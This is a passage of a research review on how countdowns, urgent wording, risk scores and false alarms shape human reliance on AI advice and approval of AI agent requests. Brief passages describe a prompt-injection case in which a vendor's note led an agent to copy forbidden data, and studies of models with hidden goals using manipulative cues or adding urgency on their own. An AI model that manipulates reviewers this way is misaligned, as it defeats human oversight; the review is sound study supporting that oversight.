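Similar experiments with AI advice let people read an explanation as well as a recommendation. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked participants to choose medicines for imaginary aliens, using a list of rules that linked symptoms to treatments. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the recommendation with the puzzle, while others had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation.

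In the main experiment, about half of the 316 participants saw timers. One timer counted down the 20-minute session. Another started at 60 seconds for each alien, turned orange at 10 and red at zero, and then continued into negative numbers. Overreliance was the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that the participant's answer matched. A perfect score was 1.

| | Time per puzzle, without and with timers | Score, without and with timers | Overreliance, without and with timers |
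|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 s, 44 s | 0.66, 0.51 | – |
| Advice before an answer | 76 s, 41 s | 0.77, 0.74 | 41%, 59% |
| Advice after an answer | 79 s, 55 s | 0.79, 0.76 | 36%, 44% |

The timers raised overreliance by 18 percentage points when the advice came first, an effect unlikely to be due to chance. When the advice came afterwards, the increase was 8 points, which could be due to chance. Among people who saw timers, those who received the advice first overrelied significantly more than those who received it afterwards. It is less certain that the timers affected them more, because the difference between the two increases is only about 1.2 times its standard error.

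Time pressure also lowered the score less when people had AI advice, by 0.03 instead of 0.15. At the average times in the table, someone who saw the advice first would solve about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes instead of 16. They would earn about 22 points instead of 12, but also lose about 8 instead of 4. Whether they would be better off overall depends on how harmful each mistake is, as it did for the hastier decision-maker in the drift-diffusion model.

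Two features of the task make the overreliance figures hard to apply to approvals. Half of the recommendations that counted as faulty were valid medicines, and accepting one to save time is less serious than approving a harmful command. The timers also did not impose a limit, since the session lasted 20 minutes whether or not people saw them and an answer after 60 seconds still counted. Swaroop and colleagues therefore tested an urgency signal that did not shorten the time available, though it had a large effect on how fast people worked.

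An earlier experiment by the same team found weaker effects. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Overreliance on advice that came first was 51% without timers and 56% with them, which was not a significant difference. The effects were weaker because people who had worked with timers stayed fast after the timers disappeared, so the untimed blocks didn't show how they would have worked if they had never been timed. Experiments that switch the same people between long and short limits may therefore underestimate the effect of time pressure. A reviewer who rushes through an emergency might also keep rushing afterwards, although this study didn't follow anyone for longer than a session.

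Some people overrelied consistently. In both experiments, participants' behaviour in the first half predicted who would overrely in the second, whereas personality questionnaires predicted little. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the more reliant half of the participants scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when it came after their own answer. The less reliant half did about equally well either way, and were faster when the advice came first. These results are exploratory and need confirmation, but they suggest that asking everyone to answer first would slow some people down for little benefit.

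When people are rushed also matters. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately varied how long people had to study a problem before giving a first answer and how long they had to reconsider it after seeing the AI's suggestion. People with more time to reconsider were more likely to follow the AI. The effect of the initial time depended on the task. Because participants tended to keep their first answers, a short limit after the advice could protect them from a bad suggestion but also keep them from accepting a good one.

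A conventional approval request shows the reviewer the machine's advice first, in the form of a proposed action. To reverse the order, the system would have to ask the reviewer what the agent should do next before showing the agent's proposal. A simpler version would hide the risk score until the reviewer had given a provisional answer.

### Ten seconds for a pathologist

Most of these participants were novices. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images alone, then repeated the estimates two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

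Without AI, the experts' estimates were wrong by an average of 13.6 percentage points with no countdown and 15.3 with one. With AI, the errors were 11.7 and 12.2 points. Experts who had both AI and a countdown were thus slightly more accurate than experts who had neither. The countdown did not significantly affect the assisted estimates.

To measure reliance, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, which reanalyses the same experiment, used

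reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

where "first" is the estimate made alone and "final" the one made with AI. If an expert first says 40%, the AI says 60% and the expert then says 50%, reliance is 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. The formula counts any change from the first estimate, however, including random variation over two weeks. Hurried estimates are probably more variable, so part of this increase may not be reliance at all.

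The researchers also counted how often the AI led someone to abandon a correct judgement. They classed an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, a threshold that matters for some genetic tests. Of 560 assisted estimates, 38 (about 7%) had been correct in the first round and became wrong after wrong advice, with 19 cases in each time condition. The AI also led to 29 corrections. By this measure, the experts did more harm than good when they followed the AI against their own first estimate, even though the AI reduced their average error.

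This result doesn't show that the countdown was harmless. With 280 estimates in each condition, the uncertainty in the difference is about 4 percentage points either way, so a true increase from 7% to 11% is compatible with the data. The 7% is also a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the chance that a wrong recommendation overturns a correct judgement must be higher.

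The overturned judgements were further from the truth under the countdown, with an average error of 27.8 points compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. But each average comes from only 19 cases, and the errors varied widely within both groups. If the cases are treated as independent, the 8.4-point gap is about 1.35 times its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it.

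*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2025), a third paper on this experiment, examines false confirmation, in which an AI repeats an error that a person has already made. Experts gave the AI's estimate more weight when it was close to their own mistaken one. The researchers expected this tendency to be stronger under the countdown, but report that it was weaker. Their evidence is the slope relating two distances, one between the expert's first estimate and the AI's, and the other between the AI's estimate and the expert's final one. The slope fell from 0.65 without the countdown to 0.56 with it.

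Greater reliance alone could explain that fall. Suppose an expert always moves a fixed fraction w of the way from the first estimate to the AI's, whether or not the two are close. Then

final − AI = (1 − w)(first − AI)

and the slope is 1 − w. An increase in w from 0.35 to 0.44 would reproduce both slopes without any confirmation bias. Rosbach and colleagues recognised this difficulty and ran a second test that separates the explanations, but they compared the two time conditions only with the first. It remains possible that experts under the countdown simply followed the AI more, regardless of whether it agreed with them.

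### Shorter time compared with higher stakes

A severity label signals that a mistake would have serious consequences, while a countdown puts the reviewer under time pressure. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, compared both kinds of pressure. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants answered, saw an AI's advice and then confirmed or changed their answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them.

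In the baseline condition, each correct answer earned a bonus of 50 cents. To raise the stakes, the researchers also deducted 80 cents for each wrong answer. To create time pressure, they paid the bonus only for correct answers given within 30 seconds. An early version of the paper reported that pressure improved people's use of AI advice. The revised version reports that higher stakes had mixed effects and that time pressure had largely consistent harmful effects.

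When people could lose money, they took 40% longer over their first answer and 10% longer to consider the AI's advice, but their accuracy barely changed. The drift-diffusion model from the previous section may explain this. People are right only about 55% of the time on these reviews, so the drift must be close to zero. At such a low drift, the average decision time grows with the square of the boundary, and taking 40% longer would raise accuracy only from 55% to about 56%. A severity label on an uninformative approval request could fail to improve accuracy for the same reason.

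Under the 30-second limit, people averaged 20 seconds, compared with 30 in the other conditions, so they hurried more than they needed to. One participant recalled that they "ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it". When the AI explained its opinion, people under time pressure gave up more of their correct answers after bad advice, but they also corrected fewer of their mistakes after good advice. If they had merely followed the AI more often, they would have corrected more mistakes, so they seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad. This finding is tentative because, in Haduong and Smith's statistical models, the type of pressure significantly predicted accuracy but did not significantly predict either measure of reliance.

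Time pressure may affect decisions with grave consequences differently. Salatino and colleagues had 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy play drone operators, who had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack. The participants attacked in 96% of cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of cases where it clearly was not, and 60% of morally difficult cases. The researchers expected time pressure to make people rely more on AI advice, but they report no effect on attack rates other than that of the type of case.

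However, the percentage of attacks is a poor measure of reliance, because increases from following advice to attack could cancel out decreases from following advice to hold fire. In the clear-cut cases, the percentage was also so close to 0% or 100% that a change would have been hard to detect.

Participants felt slightly less responsible under time pressure. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 73.3 with 15 seconds and 70.8 with 4 seconds. AI advice had a larger effect, reducing the average from 75.2 to 69.1. Both changes are small, and the experiment did not test whether people who feel less responsible check less.

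### Why the results clash

The word "limit" covers very different arrangements in these experiments.

| | Shorter limit | What happened at zero | When the advice appeared | Effect of the shorter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rieger and colleagues | 5 s | The answer counted as "no threat" | Before the image | Worse detection |
| Swaroop and colleagues | 60 s, as a recommendation | The timer turned red and ran on | Before or after an answer | More overreliance, clearly so only with advice first |
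| Rosbach and colleagues | 10 s | People could still answer, but with a blurred image | With the image | More reliance, with no more overturned judgements |
| Haduong and Smith | 30 s | People could still answer, but without a bonus | After an answer | Lower accuracy |
| Salatino and colleagues | 4 s | The next case began | After the details of the case | No reported change in attacks, and less felt responsibility |

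Only the luggage and drone experiments in the table prevented participants from making a decision after the countdown reached zero. In the pathology experiment, the interface blurred the image after three-quarters of the countdown, so experts could no longer examine it clearly. They could still enter a number, and the AI's estimate was the obvious one to use. Someone who has studied the image for seven seconds is in a different position from someone who has just read a hard logic puzzle when the timer turns red.

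The reliability of the advice explains much of the remaining disagreement. In the drone searches of Rice and colleagues, time pressure appeared to help when the aid was highly reliable. An equally strong tendency to follow Haduong and Smith's AI would have been useless, because that AI was right only half the time. The value of the advice depends on how the machine compares with the person using it on the same task. An 85% accurate aid would help someone who detects half of all threats but irritate someone who detects nine in ten.

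Experiments also define reliance on a machine differently. Swaroop and colleagues counted answers that matched faulty advice, while the main pathology measure recorded movement towards any advice, good or bad, and so can rise while decisions improve. For approvals, the nearest equivalent to overreliance is the harmful approval rate, and none of the AI-advice studies reports it together with the legitimate approval rate.

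What a person loses by deciding early depends on the task. Rosbach and colleagues describe earlier work in which time limits made people stick more closely to an AI's predictions of student performance but did not change how strongly an initial figure influenced consumers' price judgements. A pathologist can form a fair impression of an image at a glance, whereas a person who stops halfway through a chain of logical rules may have learned almost nothing. Approval requests include both kinds of task. A reviewer can recognise a wrong recipient in a second but needs longer to assess a script like the earlier "python3 setup.py".

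### From laboratory tasks to approval requests

Participants in these experiments met faults often. Half of the luggage images contained a threat, 40% of the alien recommendations were wrong or inferior, and all of the pilots' descents included a conflict. A person who approves hundreds of sound requests for each harmful one has much less reason to check them. A countdown could affect that person less than it affected the participants, because the person may have already stopped checking. The effect could also be larger if the countdown discourages the occasional careful check that would have caught a harmful request.

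The experiments also put nearly everything the participants needed on one screen. Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge that many real decisions require prior knowledge that their puzzles did not. A reviewer might have to open a file, find the user's original instruction or telephone a colleague. All of this is possible in five minutes, but almost none of it in thirty seconds. Laboratory tasks that require no outside information could therefore underestimate how much a countdown harms reviewers' decisions.

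In discussing their countdown, Rosbach and colleagues point out that much of the pressure at work comes from the number of cases waiting. A pathologist with a tray of slides can spend longer on a difficult one and make up the time on the next, but a countdown on each slide prevents that. Someone reviewing an AI agent's work may face either kind of pressure, and evidence about one could mislead a designer about the other.

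Longer experiments would come closer to ordinary work with agents. To validate a new measure of reliance on AI, *Offloading Score* (2026) had 40 people build small web applications with any AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and the other half four. The researchers assumed from earlier studies, including several described here, that people with less time rely more on AI, so a valid measure should give the one-hour group higher scores. Because this reasoning depends on the assumption, higher scores would not be independent evidence for it. To test the assumption, researchers could plant faults in the tools' code and count how many remain in each group's applications.

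## Experiments with urgent wording, countdown displays, risk scores and unreliable alarms

Swaroop and colleagues found that a countdown can change people's decisions even when it imposes no time limit. To learn how urgency signals affect approvals, an experimenter would show people the same mix of harmful and sound requests, with and without an AI-written urgency signal, and count how many of each they approved. A search up to December 2026 found no published experiment of this kind. The evidence is indirect and comes from studies of phishing messages, online shops, simulated court and loan decisions, and alarms that are often wrong.

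### The closest trial

Hossain and colleagues measured both approval rates, but they varied how much the screen showed about a request, not how urgent it looked. Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four screens to make 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
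| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| The details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

A 30-second countdown would have made little difference to most people who saw the shortest prompt, since half of their decisions took 16 seconds or less. On each of the two fullest screens, more than half of the decisions took longer than 30 seconds. The countdown would therefore have interfered most with decisions on the screens where people judged best. A trial that used only a short prompt could wrongly suggest that countdowns are harmless.

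Such a trial would also need more people. Hossain and colleagues estimated that arranging the facts around the consequence lowered harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Because precision grows with the square root of sample size, a trial would need roughly 110 people per screen instead of 20 to narrow that interval to about 5 points either way.

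Experiments have measured how manipulation by AI affects people, but they have not tested approval requests. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports nine experiments with 10,101 participants. Some participants interacted with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative cues, while others interacted with a model that had only the hidden goal. The researchers recorded how often the model used such cues and how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed compared with a control group. An experiment on approvals could use this design to separate urgency that a designer builds into the prompt from urgency that an agent adds on its own to finish its task.

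### Urgent wording in phishing messages

The sender of a phishing message asks the reader to do something harmful, such as opening a malicious link, and often gives a reason to do it immediately. Clicking the link is comparable to approving a harmful request.

In *Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing in the Workplace*, Williams, Hinds and Joinson (2018) analysed nine simulated phishing emails sent to about 62,000 employees over six weeks. They rated each email for urgency and authority (signs that it came from someone important) and compared the ratings with the clicks. They emphasise the effect of authority, which made people more likely to click.

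The study included a huge number of employees but only nine emails. Because wording varied only between emails, the estimate of its effect is less precise than the number of employees suggests. The emails also differed in subject and plausibility, so if the urgent ones happened to have more believable subjects, the effect of the subject could be mistaken for an effect of urgency.

In *Maladaptive Behaviour in Phishing Susceptibility*, however, Raywood Burke cites a 2020 study by De Bona and Paci as evidence that urgency draws even more responses than authority. Different emails and workplaces could easily produce different rankings, so neither result shows how much urgent wording increases responses in general.

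Urgent wording also seems to affect people in opposite ways. In interviews for *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), a study of fraudulent text messages tailored to their targets, eight of 25 participants brought up urgent wording. Six said it made them less likely to click, including one who described it as a way to "get you to shut off your logical brain". The other two said it made them more likely to click, one of them because a problem with a university account was something to fix right away.

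Suppose, for illustration, that urgent wording makes the two trusting people 30 percentage points more likely to click and the six wary ones 10 points less likely. The average effect is zero, but the two trusting people are now much easier to trick. A null result in a phishing experiment can therefore hide serious harm to a minority. The interviews can't show how large the real changes are, since people may be more careful when describing their habits to a researcher than when clearing an inbox.

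Phishing simulations also can't measure sensitivity, because they count clicks on harmful messages but not how often the same people ignore genuine ones. Someone who starts to distrust all urgent messages has changed their leaning, so they will avoid some frauds but also miss some real security alerts. This distrust improves sensitivity only if urgent wording is more common in fraudulent messages than in genuine ones. To separate sensitivity from leaning, an experiment would need urgent and calm versions of both fraudulent and genuine messages.

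In *Press accept to update now*, Williams, Morgan and Joinson (2017) used a pop-up that interrupts people and asks them to accept a software update, which is closer to an approval request. They studied which people are most susceptible to malicious pop-ups, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of urgent wording.

How a reviewer should respond to urgent wording from an AI agent depends largely on who wrote it. In the earlier invoice example, hidden instructions in a vendor's note led the agent to copy forbidden data. The same instructions could have made the agent mark its request as urgent. If attackers do this often, urgency becomes a sign of harm, and reviewers are right to distrust it. A label from a separate monitoring program that the attacker cannot influence deserves a different response, but reviewers can respond differently only if the screen shows where the label came from. Reviewers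 may also be less suspicious than email users, since they started the agent themselves and expect it to ask for things.

### Countdown displays in online shops

A countdown in an online shop may not reflect a real deadline. Deceptive Design's *Chapter 15* describes Hurrify, a tool for adding timers to product pages. By default, the campaign restarts when the timer reaches zero, so customers lose nothing by letting it run out.

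Tiemessen (2022), in *The Time is Ticking*, tested a timer of this kind on 245 people, who had to choose an office chair from an invented shop using a fictional work budget of $300. The shop offered a black chair and a grey one, identical except for colour, at $260 each. A control group saw only these prices. A discount group saw the grey chair marked as reduced from $320. A timer group saw the same discount with a seven-minute countdown, which restarted whenever they reloaded the page.

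| Group | People | Chose the grey chair |
|---|---|---|
| No offer | 75 | 17.3% |
| Discount | 91 | 56.0% |
| Discount and countdown | 79 | 45.6% |

The discount more than tripled the grey chair's share, but adding the countdown did not raise it further. The share was 10 points lower in the timer group than in the discount group, a difference that could be due to chance. A 95% interval calculated from the counts puts the countdown's effect between a decrease of about 25 points and an increase of about 5, so a large boost to sales is unlikely but a substantial loss is possible. Nobody gave the countdown as a reason for buying the grey chair. A few people in the timer group avoided the chair because the offer looked fake, including one who picked the "less 'sketchy'" chair.

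People in the timer group did not report significantly more time pressure than the others. The countdown lasted seven minutes, which was probably more time than anyone needed to choose between two chairs. Swaroop and colleagues' one-minute timers did speed people up, so a countdown may hurry people only if it is short enough to run out during the task. Tiemessen had planned to measure how quickly people bought the chair, but technical faults made those data unusable.

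The published version, *The Time is Ticking* (2023), concludes that deceptive timers can induce a fear of missing out. Among people who chose the grey chair, this fear averaged 2.7 out of 7 in the control group, 3.9 in the discount group and 4.4 in the timer group. Only the difference between the control and timer groups was statistically significant, and those groups differed in the discount as well as the countdown. The countdown could explain only the rise from 3.9 to 4.4, which might be due to chance.

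Other research is consistent with Tiemessen's result. Hmurovic (2020), in *Temporally Designing the Consumer Experience*, ran 26 new studies of online promotions with time limits and concluded that these promotions may be less effective than marketers generally assume. Hmurovic, Lamberton and Goldsmith (2023), in *Examining the Efficacy of Time Scarcity Marketing Promotions in Online Retail*, report that the benefits of time limits in physical shops may not appear online. They attribute this partly to shoppers recognising the limit as an attempt to persuade them.

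Hmurovic also reviewed 34 earlier studies from 19 articles. Many compared a short limit with a longer one and had no condition without a limit, so they didn't test the effect of adding one. The studies that included such a condition gave mixed results. In one, 90 adults saw a television advertised with or without the words "For one week only!!!", and the words changed neither their intention to buy nor how good they thought the deal was. In another, with 150 students, "Hurry, limited time offer" increased the intention to buy sunglasses when the decision was easy to reverse but had no effect when it was hard to reverse.

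An experiment by Suri and colleagues (2007), also in Hmurovic's review, bears more directly on how carefully people read. They asked 108 students to consider a holiday package that was available either once in the summer or every weekend. Among students who were strongly motivated to process the information, the scarce offer led to more reliance on shortcuts, less detailed thinking and poorer recall. Among students with little motivation, it had the opposite effect on all three. If the same holds for approvals, a message that time is short could make motivated reviewers less careful and unmotivated reviewers more careful.

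The shopping studies mostly measure leaning. The chairs in Tiemessen's study were equally good, so there was no wrong choice for people to detect and no way to calculate d′. Suri and colleagues' recall scores are closer to a measure of sensitivity, since people who take in less of the information have less to judge by. But a person can remember an offer without spotting what is wrong with it.

Shoppers can also look elsewhere more easily than reviewers can. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Online Shoppers Aren't Falling for Exploding Deals*, Lamberton points out that leaving a physical shop means driving to another one, while online shoppers can look around with almost no effort. A reviewer can't switch to another agent that has the same task half finished. But a reviewer who sees the same countdown every day will soon learn whether anything happens at zero, and may start ignoring a fake one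 sooner than an occasional shopper would.

### Risk scores and the weight people give to risk

A risk score could improve a reviewer's estimate of how dangerous a request is, and it could also change how much danger the reviewer is willing to accept. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports an experiment designed to separate these effects.

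The 2,140 participants were members of the public, recruited online. About half considered whether to release criminal defendants before trial, and the rest considered whether to approve government loans for home improvements. Both decisions involve aims besides avoiding risk, such as protecting a defendant's liberty or helping people with low incomes. In each group, only some participants saw a score, which gave the chance of a bad outcome in steps of 10% and came with no recommendation.

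Green and Chen also needed to know how risky each case seemed to the people deciding it. Asking them directly would have drawn their attention to risk and spoiled the comparison. A quarter of the participants therefore only estimated risks, while the rest only made decisions. Green and Chen used the average estimate for each case, with or without the score, to approximate the risk that the deciders perceived.

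In the loan setting, the score made people's estimates more accurate and much lower. The average perceived risk of default fell from 38.5% to 24.3%. Rejections should have fallen too, but they went from 22.1% to 23.1%, a change that could be due to chance. With r as the perceived risk in tens of percentage points, Green and Chen's fitted equations are:

log-odds of rejection without the score = −4.15 + 0.60r

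log-odds of rejection with the score = −3.41 + 0.65r

An applicant with a perceived risk of 30% had an 8.7% chance of rejection without the score and 18.8% with it. Without the score, the chance of rejection would have reached 18.8% only at a perceived risk of about 45%. In Green and Chen's simulations, the rejection rate would have been 14.9% if the score had only improved people's estimates of risk. It was 23.2% because the score also changed how people weighed risk.

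The score had a different effect on decisions about defendants:

log-odds of detention without the score = −2.74 + 0.60r

log-odds of detention with the score = −3.88 + 0.87r

The score made detention less likely when perceived risk was below about 42% and more likely when it was above that. Each additional 10 points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 2.39 with the score, compared with 1.82 without it. The overall detention rate fell slightly, from 44.5% to 42.1%. However, Green and Chen's simulations indicate that the greater weight on risk widened the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

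Participants seemed unaware of the change. Those who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't. Asking reviewers whether a score influences them may therefore reveal little.

In signal detection terms, better risk estimates are a gain in sensitivity, and rejecting more applicants at the same perceived risk is a shift in response bias towards refusal. The raw rejection rates alone would not have shown either change, because the two effects largely cancelled out.

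Inattention could explain part of the loan result, though. People who estimated risks could earn up to a dollar extra for accuracy, while people who made decisions earned no bonus, so the deciders may have paid less attention to the score. If they had ignored it entirely, rejections would have stayed near 22% while the other group's risk estimates fell, and this would have appeared in the analysis as a new aversion to risk. The deciders did not ignore it completely, since the applicants whose perceived risk fell most also tended to have the most favourable change in rejections.

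The steeper line for defendants calls for similar caution, because it could appear even if nobody gave risk more weight. Without a score, people's estimates for the same defendant vary widely. With a score, everyone starts from the same number, which should bring their estimates closer together and make their decisions follow the average estimate more closely. Green and Chen report that their data rule out a related explanation, that the score only made people more confident in their estimates.

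Earlier experiments by the same researchers, reported in *Disparate Interactions* and *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (both 2019), showed that people struggle to judge how good an algorithm's advice is. Green and Chen also describe an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk score made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. The experiment did not record how risky the judges thought each defendant was, so it can't show whether the score changed their estimates of risk or the weight they gave to it.

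A low risk score on an approval request may reassure reviewers less than its designer hopes. Reviewers could still refuse many sound requests with accurate low scores, either because seeing a score makes them think more about harm or because they give it little attention. An experimenter could test this by comparing decisions on requests with low scores against decisions on the same requests with no score. Green and Chen's participants had no countdown, and the scores they saw rated the chance of a bad outcome without suggesting that waiting would make things worse. Their results therefore apply to scores that warn about an action, not to scores that rate the harm from delay.

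### Alarms that are often wrong

The cry-wolf effect occurs when people respond less to warnings after false alarms. Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984) describes experiments in which he threatened volunteers with an electric shock, called it off and then threatened them again. The volunteers showed weaker physical signs of fear the second time. The experiments measured how alarmed people were and did not test whether they would also make worse decisions.

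Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, counted how often students responded to alarms while working on a main task. The alarms were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were genuine, a pattern known as probability matching. Most of the others responded to nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

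Matching is expensive when missed events are serious. Let p be the share of alarms that are right, M the cost of missing a real event and F the cost of a needless response. If people choose which alarms to answer at random, they miss a real event on p(1 − p) of alarms and respond needlessly on the same share. The average cost per alarm is

cost of matching = p(1 − p)(M + F)

Always responding leads to an average loss of (1 − p)F per alarm, and never responding leads to an average loss of pM. The table shows the total loss from 100 alarms, where a needless response counts as 1 unit and a missed event is assumed to count as 20.

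| Alarms that are right | Match the alarm's reliability | Answer every alarm | Ignore every alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 41 | 98 | 40 |
| 25% | 394 | 75 | 500 |
| 50% | 525 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 75% | 394 | 25 | 1,500 |

When an alarm is right a quarter of the time, matching causes about five times as much loss as answering every alarm. When it is right three-quarters of the time, matching causes about 16 times as much. Matching is a mixture of answering and ignoring, so its loss always lies between theirs and it can never be the best policy. When only 2% of alarms are right, ignoring them all causes slightly less loss than matching and much less than answering every one. As calculated earlier, answering every alarm becomes better than ignoring them all once a miss causes more than about 50 times as much loss as a needless response.

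The calculation assumes that people can't tell which alarms are genuine, and a response rate alone doesn't show whether they can. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are right and someone answers 25. If they choose at random, they will catch about six of the 25 real events. If they can check the situation and answer only the genuine alarms, they will catch all 25. The response rate matches the alarm's reliability in both cases, but only in the second does the person have any sensitivity beyond the alarm itself. Response rates at different levels of reliability show a change in leaning, with people becoming readier to respond as alarms improve.

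An AI monitor that flags suspicious approval requests could produce the same behaviour. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, about 2% of warnings from the detector described earlier are right. A reviewer who matches this rate by acting on a random 2% of warnings will stop only about 2% of the harmful requests the detector flags. The reviewer might do better by checking each warning for a few seconds, but experiments that only let people respond to or ignore an alarm don't test this option.

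Students in a laboratory also have little to lose from a missed alarm, whereas a reviewer who approves a harmful payment may be blamed for it. Higher stakes could make people respond to more warnings. But a reviewer who has seen hundreds of false warnings and no real ones has had no chance to learn the consequences of missing one.

Making an alarm seem more urgent mainly affects how fast people react. Haas and Casali (1995), in *Perceived Urgency of and Response Time to Multi-tone and Frequency-modulated Warning Signals in Broadband Noise*, found that people reacted faster to sounds they rated as more urgent. Reacting to a sound doesn't require judging whether a proposed action is safe. A more urgent sound might get a reviewer to look at an approval request sooner, but reaction times can't show whether the reviewer then makes a better decision.

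## Hospital monitor alarms: what observation shows about alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue means responding to alarms more slowly, or not at all, after many that needed no action. Much of the research on it comes from hospitals, because intensive care nurses hear far more alarms than students in a laboratory and have far more at stake. Strong evidence shows that bedside monitors sound too often, but the evidence that this makes nurses respond worse is weaker than many reviews suggest.

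### How a bedside monitor produces alarms

A bedside monitor tracks the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, along with readings such as blood pressure, breathing rate and blood oxygen. If a reading stays outside set limits for a few seconds, the monitor triggers an alarm. Separate software sounds its own alarms for abnormal heart rhythms. Technical alarms signal a problem with the monitoring itself, such as a loose electrode. They can matter too, because a monitor that receives too much electrical noise stops checking for abnormal rhythms, including deadly ones.

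Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, studied five intensive care units in San Francisco whose monitors had four priority levels for alarms about a patient's condition. A "crisis" alarm repeats three beeps, a "warning" gives two, an "advisory" gives one, and a "message" is silent text. Hospitals can change the level of some alarms. The manufacturer had set atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, to "message", but the hospital had raised it to "advisory".

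With the standard settings, one patient's monitor produced about 211 alarms an hour for six days. The patient had constant atrial fibrillation and a heart rate of about 130 to 135, just above the hospital's upper limit of 130. There were 15,296 alarms for the rhythm and 15,433 for the heart rate. The patient had both conditions, but the staff already knew about them. Drew and colleagues point out that the nurse could have silenced the rhythm alarm and raised the heart-rate limit to 150.

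### What the counts include

Drew and colleagues recorded all 2,558,760 alarms from 461 patients in March 2013. Most were silent messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 a day for each occupied bed.

Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms, each indicating one of six abnormal rhythms, against the recorded heart signals and other measurements. They judged 88.8% of these alarms false.

| Alarm | Priority | Number | True |
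|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | Crisis | 158 | 68% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | Crisis | 792 | 33% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | Crisis | 3,861 | 13% |
| Pause | Warning | 2,239 | 12% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | Warning | 4,361 | 5% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | Warning | 1,260 | 3% |

Overall, 18% of the crisis alarms were true, compared with 7% of the warnings. The priority level was therefore some guide to whether an alarm was true, but most crisis alarms were still false. The levels rate how serious a condition would be, not how likely it is.

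A single patient with a weak heart signal produced 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms, so the 88.8% false-alarm rate doesn't describe a typical patient. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were false too.

Many true alarms also needed no action. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that can kill, but treatment guidelines do not recommend drugs for episodes shorter than 30 seconds. One patient had 334 true alarms for it, and an implanted device ended each episode. The other patients had 168 true alarms, of which only 12 marked episodes lasting 30 seconds or more. Those 12 episodes were life-threatening and occurred in six patients, five of whom died. A nurse would have heard more than 300 ventricular tachycardia alarms, true and false, for each of these emergencies.

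Published figures for false alarms differ widely. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one study in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and another in which the monitor had properly detected a change or fault in only 16.9%. This may be partly because researchers define a good alarm differently. In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) call an alarm valid if it correctly describes the patient's condition, and actionable if it is valid and also led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. In the children's intensive care unit they studied, 75.6% of alarms about patients' conditions were valid, but only 12.9% were actionable. Depending on the definition, a researcher could report that a quarter of these alarms were useless or that nearly nine in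 ten were. On the general ward, 38.9% were valid and 1.0% were actionable.

### Opinions, deaths and how reviews merge them

Alarm counts do not show how nurses respond. Most researchers have studied nurses' responses by asking nurses to report them, without agreeing on what alarm fatigue is. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found that many described the term only loosely or not at all. The review lists 27 methods of measurement, but it counts one questionnaire nine times because nine studies used it. Of the 27, 16 are questionnaires and only six are direct observations or measurements.

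Michels and colleagues propose a definition of alarm fatigue that includes sensory overload and emotional strain as well as reduced responsiveness, but these need not occur together. A nurse who finds the noise maddening but answers every alarm within a minute could score high on a questionnaire and show no alarm fatigue in a study of response times. A calm nurse who has stopped answering would score low on the questionnaire, even though the response times would show fatigue.

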